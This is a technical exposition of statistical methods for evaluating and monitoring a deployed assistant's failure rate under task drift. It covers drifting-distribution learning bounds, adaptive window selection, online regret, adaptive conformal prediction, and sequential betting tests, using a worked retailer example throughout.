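Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements*, assumed that the inputs always come from the same unknown distribution and that only the right answers change. They measured drift by the probability of drawing an input whose right answer has just changed. For rules that divide the inputs by a flat boundary or enclose them in a box, they showed that no algorithm can keep its error near ε if the drift exceeds a constant times ε²/d, even with unlimited computing power. For a broad range of classes of rules, they also found an efficient algorithm that tolerates somewhat slower drift, of order ε²/(d² ln(1/ε)).

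In *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, Bartlett (1992) had already let the distribution of inputs change, and gave necessary and sufficient conditions on how fast it may do so. He also considered a changing joint distribution of inputs and answers, which covers every kind of drift the retailer faces, and gave a rate of change slow enough for learning to succeed from a finite number of examples.

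Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, nearly determined how fast the distribution can drift in Bartlett's setting before learning fails. A learner can come within ε of the best rule in the class if the total variation distance Δ between successive distributions is at most of order ε³/(d log(1/ε)), but in general it cannot if Δ exceeds the order of ε³/d. Solving Δ = ε³/d for ε gives the cube root again, ε = (dΔ)^(1/3). Long later removed the logarithm from the first condition.

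Barve and Long could allow a faster drift, of order ε²/(d log(1/ε)), if one fixed rule in the class gives every right answer and only the inputs drift. Without noise, the statistical error falls roughly as d/k instead of √(d/k), and balancing d/k against kΔ gives a total error of order √(dΔ). At a drift of one in a million and d = 1, the square root is 0.1% and the cube root is 1%. An evaluator benefits similarly when the system almost never fails, because the sampling error of a very low failure rate is also small.

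*Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* studies the case where inputs and correct answers drift at the same time, and describes an algorithm whose error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. It also bounds a learner's cumulative error when only the average drift is limited, which allows a few large changes if there is little drift the rest of the time.

All these bounds measure drift over every possible set of tasks, including sets that make no difference to the learner. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, replaced this distance with the discrepancy, the largest change in expected loss for any rule the learner might choose. In one of their examples, two distributions cover tall rectangles that extend in opposite directions, so they hardly overlap. The available rules use only the horizontal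 coordinate, which has the same distribution in both, so the discrepancy is zero. Their bound for the next period keeps the cube root and adds another Δ for the step to a distribution nobody has sampled.

An evaluator has only one "rule" to consider, the deployed system, so the discrepancy is just the change in that system's failure rate. The retailer whose refund requests grow by two points a week can therefore use a drift limit of 0.2 points, provided that the limit applies to the failure rate and not to the whole task distribution. However, this limit applies only to the deployed system. If a new version of the assistant failed on half of all refund requests, the same growth in refunds would raise its failure rate much faster.

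### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

To choose the best window, the operator needs to know Δ, and few operators do. If they overestimate Δ, they throw away useful data, and if they underestimate it, their estimate is more biased than they think. In 2019, Hanneke and Yang posed the problem of choosing the window from the data alone. Mazzetto and Upfal solved it for independent observations, even with only one per period, in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023).

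Their algorithm starts with the most recent observation and repeatedly tries to double the window. At each step it compares the data in the current window with the data in a window twice as long. If the two differ by no more than a multiple of the expected sampling error, the algorithm accepts the longer window. Otherwise, the distribution must have changed within the longer window, and the algorithm stops. It can miss a change too small to distinguish from sampling noise, but such a change adds little to an error that already includes that noise.

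The algorithm never estimates Δ, yet its error is within a constant factor of the best error bound that any fixed window could achieve. The constants in the proof exceed 20, so the theorem shows how the error scales but gives no usable margins for a sample of 400. Mazzetto and Upfal also proved that no algorithm can do better in general by more than a constant factor.

Their bound depends on how far the past distributions are from the present one, not on the sum of the steps in between. Suppose the share of refund requests alternates between 10% and 12%. The share moves two points every week, but no past week is more than two points from the current one. A method that adds up the steps would discard most of the history, whereas the adaptive method can use all of it. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, adapted the approach to estimating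 the task distribution itself when the list of possible outcomes is unknown or infinite, as when customers keep asking new questions.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, address the evaluator's problem directly. They estimate the current error of a given model from batches of scored data, in four steps:

1. For every window, from the latest period alone to the whole history, compute the average loss.
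2. Attach a margin for sampling error, based on the variance of the losses in that window.
3. Compare each window's average with the averages of all shorter windows. Subtract both margins from each difference, and take the largest remainder, or zero if nothing remains, as the window's estimated bias.
4. Choose the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and margin.

Suppose the retailer's assistant failed on 2% of 400 sampled tasks in each of the last four weeks and on 6% in each week before that, and let the margin be two standard errors. The margin is 1.4 points for the latest week alone and 0.70 points for the last four weeks. The eight-week average is 4%, with a margin of 0.69 points. That average is two points above the four-week average, and subtracting both margins leaves 0.61 points, so the eight-week window scores 0.61 + 0.69 = 1.30. The four-week window has no visible bias,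 so it is chosen with a score of 0.70, the lowest of the three.

The six-week window comes close, with a score of 0.73, although its average of 3.3% is 1.3 points too high. Its bias is just small enough to fall within the two margins. The doubling algorithm has the same weakness, and the guarantee allows for it. With high probability, the error of the chosen estimate is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest achievable sum of true bias and sampling margin, up to a logarithmic factor. If there is one observation per period and the average loss drifts by at most Δ, the error is again of order Δ^(1/3), and the evaluator does not have to supply Δ.

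Han and colleagues tested a version of the method that chooses among several models. One dataset contained 118,883 machine-learning preprints from 200 weeks, and the task was to estimate the share about deep learning, which drifted slowly. The adaptive method had a mean excess error of 2.4 thousandths, compared with 6.7 when models were chosen using only the latest week's data and 1.7 for the best fixed window, 64 weeks. The other dataset contained 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months and changed more abruptly. The adaptive method's mean squared error, measured on the logarithm of the price, was 0.071, compared with 0.069 for the best fixed window, four months, and 0.095 for the longest. A fixed window did slightly better than the adaptive method on each dataset, but the best window for the preprints did badly on the apartments, and an evaluator does not know in advance which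 kind of drift to expect. The experiments compare models and do not check whether the error bounds hold. Han and colleagues also set to zero a constant that the proof requires in the sampling margin.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift*, use the same idea to choose which past errors to build prediction sets from. The probability that a set contains the true answer differs from its target by at most the order of the sampling error plus the largest total variation distance between the present and any period in the window. This bound holds with high probability for the calibration data the analyst actually has, whereas the standard conformal guarantee averages over all the datasets the analyst might have drawn.

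Han and colleagues then divided the Dubai sales into weeks and aimed for prediction intervals that contain 90% of prices. The adaptive method missed this target by 3.1 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on how much data the price model was trained on. A fixed window of 16 weeks missed by about 3.0 points, and the latest week alone by about 6.3. The weighting method of Barber and colleagues, which gives older data less influence at a rate set in advance, missed by 3.6 to 6.4 points. Han and colleagues had reduced some constants in their formulas because the theoretical values were too large, so these results support the general method more than the exact procedure in the proof.

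### Past drift and future drift

None of these adaptive methods produces a forecast. Both papers by Han, Huang and Wang guarantee a result for the current period, and Mazzetto and Upfal estimate the current distribution. These methods can choose a window from the data without knowing Δ because any drift that matters for that choice has already happened and left traces in the data. The Δ in r_{t+h} ≤ r_t + hΔ covers future weeks, and the two-futures proof shows that no method can work it out from past data alone.

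The operator might try to estimate Δ from past drift and assume that the future will be similar. This is reasonable for many businesses, but the assumption could be wrong, and even past drift is hard to measure. With 400 tasks a week and a failure rate of 2%, the difference between two weekly estimates has a standard error of one point, five times the drift limit of 0.2 points. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 39,000 scored tasks a week. Comparing months instead of weeks makes slow drift easier to see, but a long period of little drift does not show that the next policy change will be small. How fast real workloads change is an empirical question, and it also affects how often retesting is worthwhile.

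In *Learning Whenever Learning Is Possible* (2021), Steve Hanneke looked for the weakest assumptions about a data-generating process that still allow a learner to bring its long-run average error to zero, whatever fixed rule determines the right answers. Many processes that drift with no speed limit meet these assumptions, but some processes do not. His results do not help with next week's forecast, because they concern long-run averages and assume that the rule never changes.

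### Declaring a family of distributions

Any forecast needs an assumption, but the operator can choose one that people can inspect. They can list the task distributions the evaluation is meant to cover instead of guessing how fast the tasks will drift. In their ICML paper *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) work out how many tests this takes. The evaluator declares a family of distributions and must, with high probability, estimate the system's expected loss to within ε under all of them simultaneously.

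Testing each of m distributions separately takes on the order of m/ε² tests, apart from a logarithmic factor, and if the distributions have no tasks in common, no method needs substantially fewer. If they overlap, the evaluator can use one sample for all of them, drawn from a single distribution q chosen to cover the whole family. To estimate the loss under a member p, the evaluator multiplies the score on each task z by p(z)/q(z), which corrects for tasks that are more or less common under p than under q. The more these weights vary, the more tests the evaluator needs. Wu and colleagues measure the variation by the family's χ²-radius V, which is small when some q is close to every member. About (1 + V) log(m)/ε² tests are enough, so for a fixed V the number of tests grows only logarithmically with m.

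For the retailer, the family could contain every mixture of order questions and refund requests, with the distribution of tasks within each kind fixed. If the operator draws half the sample from each kind, no weight exceeds 2 and V is at most 1, so covering all the mixtures takes at most about twice as many tests as covering one. Suppose 1,000 order questions produce 10 failures and 1,000 refund requests produce 110. With probability at least 95%, the true failure rate is below 1.83% for order questions and below 13.1% for refund requests. The overall rate is then below 5% in any week when refund requests make up at most 28% of the work.

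Unlike the bound based on a drift limit, this one does not loosen with time, and it permits sudden jumps, provided that the distribution stays within the declared family. Part of this condition is easy to check. The operator can track the share of refund requests each week without scoring any answers, and can withdraw the claim if it passes 28%.

The rest of the condition is harder to check. If the retailer shortens its return period, the distribution leaves the family, but the share of refund requests may not change, so the weekly count may not reveal the shift. Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows the whole family from the start, and leave partly known families to future work. Their model also does not include time, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely next month's distribution is to belong to the family.

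When the declared family is infinite, Wu and colleagues choose a finite set of distributions such that every member of the family is within a total variation distance of ε/2 of one of them. Testing the finite set to within ε/2 then covers the whole family to within ε, by the same inequality that gave the additive drift bound.

But a family can also be too broad for any practical number of tests. If it includes a separate distribution for every input, the claim is about the worst case. Wu and colleagues show that an evaluator who can only query the system, without inspecting how it works, may then need exponentially many tests, even to count the failing inputs approximately. In their proof, a block of failures sits at a random place among the inputs. For 40-bit inputs, of which there are about a trillion, 270 million queries are too few to reliably distinguish a system that never fails from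 one that fails on 1,001 inputs.

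## The view that averages can be guaranteed for any sequence

The two-futures proof applies to a fixed assistant and a claim about one later week. If the system may change after each mistake, some guarantees about a long-run average or a comparison hold for every sequence of task distributions, even one that an opponent picks to make the system fail. These guarantees come from online learning, the study of algorithms that repeatedly make a decision, observe the resulting loss and decide again.

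### Four kinds of regret

Suppose the retailer keeps two versions of its assistant. Version A applies the 30-day return period and version B the 14-day one. The policy changes after week 50 of 100. Version A fails on 2% of tasks before the change and 4% after it, while version B fails on 4% before and 2% after. Each week the operator decides what share of the work to give each version, then scores both on the same sample of tasks.

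Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of a comparison strategy over the same sequence. For static regret, the comparison strategy is the best single choice for the whole period. Versions A and B both have an average failure rate of 3% over the 100 weeks, so an operator who uses version A throughout has no static regret, even though version A has failed twice as often as version B since week 51.

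Tracking regret, which dates to Herbster and Warmuth's 1998 work on tracking the best expert, allows the comparison strategy a limited number of switches. A strategy with one switch averages 2%, so an operator who stays with version A has a tracking regret of one percentage point a week, or 100 points in total. Dynamic regret allows any number of switches, and its comparison strategy is usually defined as the best choice in every period.

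Interval regret is the largest static regret over any run of consecutive weeks. Hazan and Seshadhri studied it in 2009 for learners in changing environments. For the operator who stays with version A, the worst run is weeks 51 to 100, with a regret of 2 points a week. A bound on interval regret also limits tracking regret. With m switches, T weeks divide into m + 1 runs. If the regret over every run of k weeks is at most c√k, the regrets of these runs add up to at most c√((m + 1)T).

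Zinkevich showed in 2003 that a simple rule, online gradient descent, keeps static regret to the order of √T for any sequence of convex costs. For the retailer, let x_t be the share of work that goes to version B in week t, and let g_t be version B's failure rate minus version A's. After each week, the operator moves some of the work to the version that did better:

x_{t+1} = x_t − ηg_t,

stopping at 0 or 1 if the step would go further. For any fixed share u,

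(x_{t+1} − u)² ≤ (x_t − u)² − 2ηg_t(x_t − u) + η²g_t².

The product g_t(x_t − u) is exactly the regret for week t. When the operator adds up these inequalities, the squared distances cancel except for the first, which is at most 1, and the last, which is at least 0. If the two failure rates never differ by more than G, this leaves

regret ≤ 1/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

which equals G√T for η = 1/(G√T). With G at 2 points and 100 weeks, the total is 20 points, or 0.2 points a week. The operator's average failure rate is at most 3.2% in the example. For any other sequence with the same G, it is at most 0.2 points above that of the better version.

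This does not contradict the two-futures proof, because regret is only a comparison. If both versions fail every task from Monday on, the regret for those weeks is zero even though the operator's failure rate is 100%.

### When the best choice keeps moving

An operator would prefer low dynamic regret, but that requires a limit on change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, measure change by the total variation of the costs. If f_t(x) is the cost of choice x in period t, then

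V_T = Σ max_x |f_t(x) − f_{t−1}(x)|,

where the sum runs over periods 2 to T. This allows steady drift as well as a few large jumps. For the retailer, f_t(x) is the failure rate when version B gets share x. It cannot change by more than the total variation distance between successive task distributions, so a drift limit of Δ a week implies V_T ≤ ΔT.

Their method takes an algorithm with low static regret and restarts it every B periods. Within each batch, static regret is of order √B, which adds up to about T/√B over all the batches. The best fixed choice in a batch is itself worse than the best choice in each period, but only by a limited amount. If the costs move by v within a batch, the choice that was best in its first period is never more than 2v from the best in a later one. Over all batches, this adds at most 2BV_T. The two terms balance when B is of order (T/V_T)^(2/3), and dynamic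 regret is then of order

V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3).

Besbes and colleagues also prove that if the loss functions are convex and the feedback is a noisy gradient, no method can in general do better by more than a constant factor. If the loss functions curve upwards at least as strongly as some parabola, the order improves to √(V_T T).

The restarting method needs V_T to set the batch length. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives an algorithm that reaches the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, without using V_T and with feedback only on the choices it makes.

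Dividing the regret by T gives (V_T/T)^(1/3) per period, the cube root of the average drift, as in the theory of learning from drifting distributions. If drift slows so that V_T grows only like √T, the average regret shrinks to zero, but halving it takes 64 times as many periods. If the tasks keep drifting at a steady pace, V_T grows in proportion to T and the average regret does not shrink. Besbes and colleagues prove that when V_T grows this fast, every method has a dynamic regret proportional to T in the worst case, so no method can guarantee that its average performance will approach that of the best choice.

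### Adaptive conformal inference

Prediction sets allow a more concrete guarantee, that the long-run average miss rate approaches a stated figure. Suppose the assistant also tells customers when their parcels will arrive. A model predicts a date, and the assistant quotes a range around it that should contain the actual delivery date 90% of the time, so the target miss rate α is 0.1. Standard conformal prediction uses about the 90th percentile of past errors as the margin around the predicted date. That margin will be too narrow if deliveries become less predictable.

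Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the percentile move. The range for parcel t is

C_t = {y : S_t(y) ≤ Q_t(1 − α_t)}.

Here S_t(y) is the distance between a date y and the predicted date, Q_t(p) is the p-quantile of past errors, and α_t is a working miss rate that starts at α_1 = 0.1. Once the parcel has arrived, err_t is 1 if the range missed the true date and 0 if it did not. The next working rate is

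α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Gibbs and Candès used a step size γ of 0.005. A miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the next range. The range includes every possible date if α_t falls below 0 and is empty if α_t rises above 1.

The proof of the guarantee has two steps. The first shows that α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When α_t is below 0, the range includes every date, so the next result is a hit and α_t rises. When it is above 1, the range is empty, so the next result is a miss and α_t falls. Each update moves α_t by less than γ, so it can't go more than γ below 0 or above 1.

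The second step adds up the updates for the first T parcels:

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ Σ (α − err_t).

All the intermediate values have cancelled. Rearranging gives

|(1/T) Σ err_t − α| = |α_{T+1} − α_1|/(γT) ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT).

The argument does not rely on a distribution. It holds with certainty, not just with 95% probability, for every sequence of parcels and any prediction model, however bad.

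The drawback is slow convergence. With α = α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the actual miss rate is guaranteed only to be within 18.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 parcels and within 1.8 points after 10,000. This is fast enough for a retailer that ships thousands of parcels a day, but a system that received one outcome a week would need 19 years to collect 1,000 outcomes.

The formula limits excess misses, which matter most to customers, more tightly than the 18.1-point bound suggests. The miss rate can exceed its target only if α_{T+1} has fallen below α_1, and α_{T+1} cannot fall below −γ. The excess is therefore at most (α_1 + γ)/(γT), or 2.1 points after 1,000 parcels and 0.2 after 10,000. The 18.1-point bound is larger because it also covers ranges that are too wide and miss too rarely.

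Misses can still cluster. If the working rate is 0.1, the assistant can miss 23 times in a row before the range includes every date. If a long period with few misses has raised the working rate to just above 1, it could miss 223 times in a row.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show results for four on which a fixed percentile clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility the fixed method did not cover during the 2008 financial crisis. For these four, the adaptive method's coverage over 500 trading days stayed within the range that independent misses at a rate of 10% would produce. But when they measured errors in absolute terms instead of relative to the predicted volatility, coverage varied much more around 90%. The long-run guarantee is the same for both measures, so it cannot explain why local coverage was good with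 the first.

They also give a result for single steps, but it needs assumptions. In their model, a hidden state that changes at random determines the distribution of the data, and the method has run long enough to settle down. Under further smoothness conditions, the average squared difference between the true miss rate at a given step and the target is at most

L(1 + γ)s/γ + Lγ/2,

where s is the average change per step in the ideal working rate, and L measures how sharply the true miss rate responds to the working rate. Even in the ideal case of L = 1 and no shift at all, a γ of 0.005 allows a typical difference of 5 points around the 10% target.

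### Meeting the target with useless answers

A procedure can meet the long-run target without using any data. For example, it could give a range that includes every date for nine parcels out of ten, and an empty range for the tenth. It would miss exactly 10% of the time on any sequence, but none of its ranges would be useful to a customer.

The adaptive method can turn into this procedure. If γ is 10, a hit raises α_t by 1 and a miss lowers it by 9. Of every ten ranges, eight or nine then include every date, and exactly one misses. The bound on the miss rate is tighter than before, at 0.11 points after 1,000 parcels. A small γ does not always prevent the problem. If the delivery dates become so erratic that every finite range misses, the assistant with γ at 0.005 will, after the first run of misses, quote about nine ranges that include every date for each finite one. The average stays on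 target only because most ranges include every date.

Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, use regret to rule out the empty alternation. They let the algorithm choose the margin s directly and compare it with the smallest margin S_t that would have included the true answer. The loss is the pinball loss,

max{(1 − α)(S_t − s), α(s − S_t)}.

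With a 90% target, the loss is 0.9 for each day the margin is too small and 0.1 for each day it is too large. Suppose every prediction is wrong by exactly two days and the widest possible margin is 30 days. A constant margin of two days has no loss. A procedure that uses a margin of 30 days for nine predictions in ten and zero days for the other has an average loss of 2.7, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

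The update of Gibbs and Candès, applied to the margin, is gradient descent on this loss. With a well-chosen step size, its static regret is at most of order D√T, where D is the largest possible margin. As Bhatnagar and colleagues stress, neither guarantee implies the other without assumptions about the data, and each algorithm needs a separate proof of each.

### Guarantees over shorter stretches

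A method with low static regret can still set poor margins over long stretches. Bhatnagar and colleagues consider a sequence whose required margin is 1 in the first half and 100 in the second. The best constant margin for a 90% target is 100, which is far too wide for the first half. They therefore aim for low interval regret, which they call strongly adaptive regret.

Their algorithm, SAOCP, starts a new copy of a basic learner at every step and gives each copy a limited lifetime. Copies that start at odd-numbered steps have the shortest lifetime. The lifetime doubles for steps divisible by 2, doubles again for those divisible by 4, and so on, so the number of copies active at step t grows only like log t. SAOCP averages their margins, giving more weight to copies that have performed well. After a sudden change, a newly started copy is unaffected by the older data and can soon receive most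 of the weight.

The interval regret is at most 15D√(k(log T + 1)) for all interval lengths k at once. No algorithm can improve much on the order √k, but the constant is large. With T at 10,000, the bound is lower than the largest possible loss only for intervals longer than about 2,800 steps, so it guarantees nothing for shorter ones. Low regret is also not the same as coverage. Bhatnagar and colleagues prove approximately correct coverage on every interval only under conditions on the distributions, including a limit on how much the ideal margin varies within the interval.

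Each copy of the basic learner in SAOCP uses a step size that shrinks as past gradients accumulate. On its own, this learner also has a coverage guarantee for any sequence, but its coverage error shrinks only like T^(−1/4) log T, much more slowly than the 1/T rate of a constant step size. Smaller steps make the margins steadier, but the method takes longer to correct a run of misses.

In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès addressed the choice of step size, γ, by running several copies of their update with different values and combining the results. The method adapts to shifts of unknown size. Its bounds also limit the error in local coverage if coverage changes smoothly with the working miss rate.

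Bhatnagar and colleagues compared several methods on 4,227 daily time series with a coverage target of 90%. With a model based on boosted trees, standard conformal prediction covered 76.9% of outcomes and SAOCP covered 86.9%. In the 20-step window of each series where coverage was furthest from the target, the average error was 47 percentage points for the standard method and 21 for SAOCP, with the other adaptive methods in between. Some of this error is chance. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of exactly 10%, a test of 120 steps would usually still contain a 20-step window with four or more misses.

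More recent work tries to speed up recovery after a change. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) compares a method that revises earlier results as new data arrive with forward methods, which leave earlier results unchanged. In one simulation with an abrupt shift at step 251, the retrospective method covered 90.5% of outcomes with intervals averaging 2.9 units wide. Four forward methods that used the update of Gibbs and Candès covered between 91.4% and 95.8%, with average widths between 3.9 and 6.3. All five met the 90% target on average, but the forward methods needed wider intervals and adapted poorly after the shift. The evidence comes from simulations in which the researchers chose the shifts, so it does not establish how much the method would help with real workloads.

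### Bounding the loss of coverage

Barber and colleagues still aim to cover the next outcome, and they calculate how much drift can reduce coverage. Their method gives each past error a weight fixed in advance. For example, with a number ρ below 1, the latest error gets weight ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on. The next error, still unknown, gets a weight of 1 and is treated as infinitely large. The margin is the smallest that covers errors making up at least 90% of the total weight.

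If the observations are independent, coverage falls short of 90% by at most

2 Σ w_i d(Z_i, Z_{n+1}),

where w_i is the share of the weight on past observation i, and the distance is the total variation distance between its distribution and that of the next observation. The bound therefore becomes tighter if the observations with the most weight come from distributions close to the next one. A sharper version uses only the distribution of the prediction errors, so changes in the inputs do not matter if they leave the errors alone.

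If the distribution moves by at most ε with each parcel, coverage falls by at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ε at 0.01 percentage points and ρ at 0.99, that limit is 2 percentage points. If the distribution instead changed abruptly k parcels ago and has been stable since, coverage falls by at most ρ^k. With ρ at 0.99, that limit is 37 points after 100 parcels and 5 points after 300.

With a smaller ρ, data from the old distribution loses weight faster, but less data is left to set the margin. If ρ is 0.9 or below, the unseen error alone has more than 10% of the weight, so a 90% range has to include every date.

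On the Australian electricity data, standard conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes on average, and the weighted version covered 89.0%. When Barber and colleagues also fitted the prediction model mainly to recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than the standard ones. When they randomly shuffled the data as a control, the standard method covered 89.9%.

Unlike the long-run guarantee of Gibbs and Candès, this bound concerns the next outcome. But it contains distances between past distributions and one that nobody has sampled, so an operator can calculate a number from it only by assuming a limit on drift. Han and colleagues, whose windowed prediction sets also aim for good coverage at a particular time, point out that good coverage at each time implies good coverage in the long run. The converse is false, as the alternation between all-inclusive and empty ranges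 shows.

### What the guarantee certifies

The same kind of update can control the failure rate of the retailer's assistant. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe rolling risk control, a method by Feldman and co-authors that extends the approach of Gibbs and Candès from misses to any bounded loss. Suppose the assistant passes a task to a member of staff whenever its confidence is below a threshold ψ_t between 0 and 1, and that staff always answer correctly. After each task, the operator sets

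ψ_{t+1} = ψ_t + γ(z_t − 0.05),

where z_t is 1 if the assistant gave a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. A failure raises the threshold, and from 1 upwards staff handle everything. If the threshold starts at 0 and γ is 0.005, the telescoping argument limits the average failure rate to 7.0% after 10,000 tasks and 5.2% after 100,000, whatever the customers ask.

The guarantee covers the assistant, threshold, staff and feedback together. If the work shifts entirely to tasks that the assistant fails, the average failure rate still approaches 5%, because staff end up answering 95% of the tasks, even though the assistant on its own would fail all of them. An operator who wants to know whether the assistant still performs well would learn more from the share of tasks that go to staff than from the average failure rate.

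The guarantee also depends on correct feedback. The operator has to score every answer, or use a random sample for the updates and accept a guarantee for the sampled tasks only. At 400 scored tasks a week, scoring 10,000 takes 25 weeks. The telescoping argument applies only to recorded failures, so if a third of the failures go unnoticed, a recorded rate of 5% means a true rate of 7.5%. Feedback may also come late. A parcel's arrival date is unknown for days, while the assistant quotes ranges for thousands of other parcels. Gibbs and Candès assume that each outcome arrives before the next prediction and leave delayed and batched outcomes as an open problem.

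Timans and colleagues contrast this continual adjustment with a sequential test, which uses similar evidence to raise an alarm when the risk is too high. The adjusting procedure instead keeps changing the threshold, and its guarantee holds only while the feedback continues. If the operator stops scoring on Friday and leaves the threshold where it is, the system is fixed from then on, and the two-futures proof applies to it again.

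## The view that one should keep testing instead of forecasting

An operator who distrusts every assumption about next week's tasks can leave the assistant running, keep scoring a random sample of its answers, and withdraw it once they have enough evidence that its failure rate has risen above 5%. If the failure rate stays within that limit, this procedure can keep the probability of withdrawing the assistant by mistake below 5% over its whole working life, however the tasks change. If the failure rate does rise above the limit, the procedure does not cap how many customers get wrong answers before the assistant is withdrawn.

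### Detectors that watch the error rate

Researchers who study data streams usually evaluate a model by test-then-train, also called prequential evaluation. They test the model on each new example before training it on that example, so every score comes from an example the model had not yet learned from. A plain average of these scores includes early mistakes the model no longer makes, so many researchers average over a recent window or give old scores less weight.

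DDM, the drift detection method that Gama and colleagues published in 2004, detects a rise in the failure rate in this record. After i tasks it computes the failure rate p_i and its standard error s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i), and it stores as p_min and s_min the values whose sum was lowest. It issues a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares a drift when it reaches p_min + 3s_min. If the lowest sum came after 400 tasks with 8 failures, p_min is 2%, s_min is 0.7%, and DDM declares a drift when p_i + s_i reaches 4.1%. If the failure rate on new tasks jumps to 10% right after those 400 tasks, DDM declares a drift about 80 tasks later.

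ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, keeps a window of recent scores and tries every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the parts contain n₀ and n₁ scores, and n is their sum, it declares a change when the two averages differ by more than

√((1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ)/2).

It then drops the oldest scores and continues with a shorter window. With 400 tasks in each part and δ at 5%, the averages would have to differ by 17 percentage points before it drops any scores, so Bifet and Gavaldà also give a tighter threshold that uses the variance of the scores.

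Neither detector limits the probability that it will ever raise a false alarm. DDM's margin of three standard errors would be cautious for a single check, but DDM checks after every task. ADWIN's δ limits the probability of a false alarm at each step, but the probability of at least one false alarm grows with the number of steps. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) demonstrates the problem with simulated yes-or-no outcomes whose true average never changes. The paper uses an ordinary lower confidence bound that is wrong 10% of the time when computed once. When the bound was recomputed as data arrived, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%.

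The operator could divide the permitted error among the checks, as with the weekly bounds, but this does not account for successive checks sharing most of their data. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the resulting bounds were looser than those from a method based on betting.

### Testing by betting

The operator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most 5%. After each scored task, they multiply the wealth by

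1 + λ(x − 0.05),

where x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The number λ, between 0 and 20, is the size of the bet, and the operator must set it before seeing the score. With λ at 1.05, a failure doubles the wealth and a success reduces it by about 5%. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20.

False alarms are rare because the expected wealth never rises above its starting value of 1 as long as the probability of failure on each task is at most 5%. If p_t is the probability that the system fails task t, given everything that has happened so far, then the expected value of the next factor is 1 + λ(p_t − 0.05), which is at most 1 when p_t is at most 5%.

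Suppose the operator stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The expected wealth after T tasks is still at most 1. Since wealth is never negative, its expected value is also at least 20 times the probability that it has reached 20 by then. That probability is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%. This bound holds for every T, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is also at most 5%. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

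The proof holds even if the tasks are dependent and their distribution changes completely after every task, provided that p_t never exceeds 5%. The operator may also check the wealth as often as they like and change λ in response to earlier scores. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

The condition on p_t is stricter than a limit on the average. Suppose the assistant fails on 2% of tasks over the year but on 20% during snowstorms, when it promises delivery dates that vans can't meet. After several failures in a row, a storm is probably under way, so the next task is more than 5% likely to fail. The false-alarm guarantee then no longer applies, even though the yearly average is well within the limit.

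### How long a true alarm takes

If the failure rate is 10% from the first task on, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.1 ln 2 + 0.9 ln 0.947 = 0.0207

per task. It has to reach ln 20, which is 3.0, so the alarm takes roughly 145 tasks, of which about 15 are failures. (The true average is somewhat higher, because the last failure usually takes the wealth past 20.) If the operator scores one answer in fifty, the assistant handles about 7,250 tasks in that time and gets about 725 of them wrong.

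A smaller excess takes far longer to detect. At a failure rate of 5.5%, even the best constant bet needs about 11,700 scored tasks, or 29 weeks at 400 a week. A bet that suits a rate of 10% (λ = 1.05) may never detect the smaller excess, because its wealth tends to shrink whenever the true rate is below 7.2%. So the failure rate may be above 5% even if the test never raises an alarm.

Few operators know in advance how bad a failure rate to expect. Timans and colleagues therefore compute λ from the mean m and variance v of the earlier scores. For a 5% limit, their formula is

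λ = (m − 0.05)/(v + (m − 0.05)²),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 10. When the recorded rate is 10%, this gives a λ of 0.54, about half the ideal bet, and a typical delay of about 180 tasks instead of 145. In return, the operator does not have to guess the new failure rate and loses nothing while the recorded rate is below 5%.

### Changes that come late

These delays assume that the failure rate is too high from the start. If the rate is instead an acceptable 2% for the first 400 tasks and then jumps to 10%, a test with λ fixed at 1.05 loses almost all its wealth before the jump, falling to less than a millionth of the starting value. The wealth must recover before it can reach 20, so the alarm comes about 900 tasks after the jump.

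The formula of Timans and colleagues avoids the loss, but it has a delay too. If the operator averages all the earlier scores, betting starts only about 240 tasks after the change, when the recorded rate passes 5%. Averaging only a window of recent scores shortens the delay. Timans and colleagues recommend such windows but warn that they make the monitor more sensitive to a few misleading scores. The 5% guarantee still holds if the window affects only the size of the bet. If the operator also removes old losses from the wealth, the proof fails, because the wealth then has repeated chances to reach 20.

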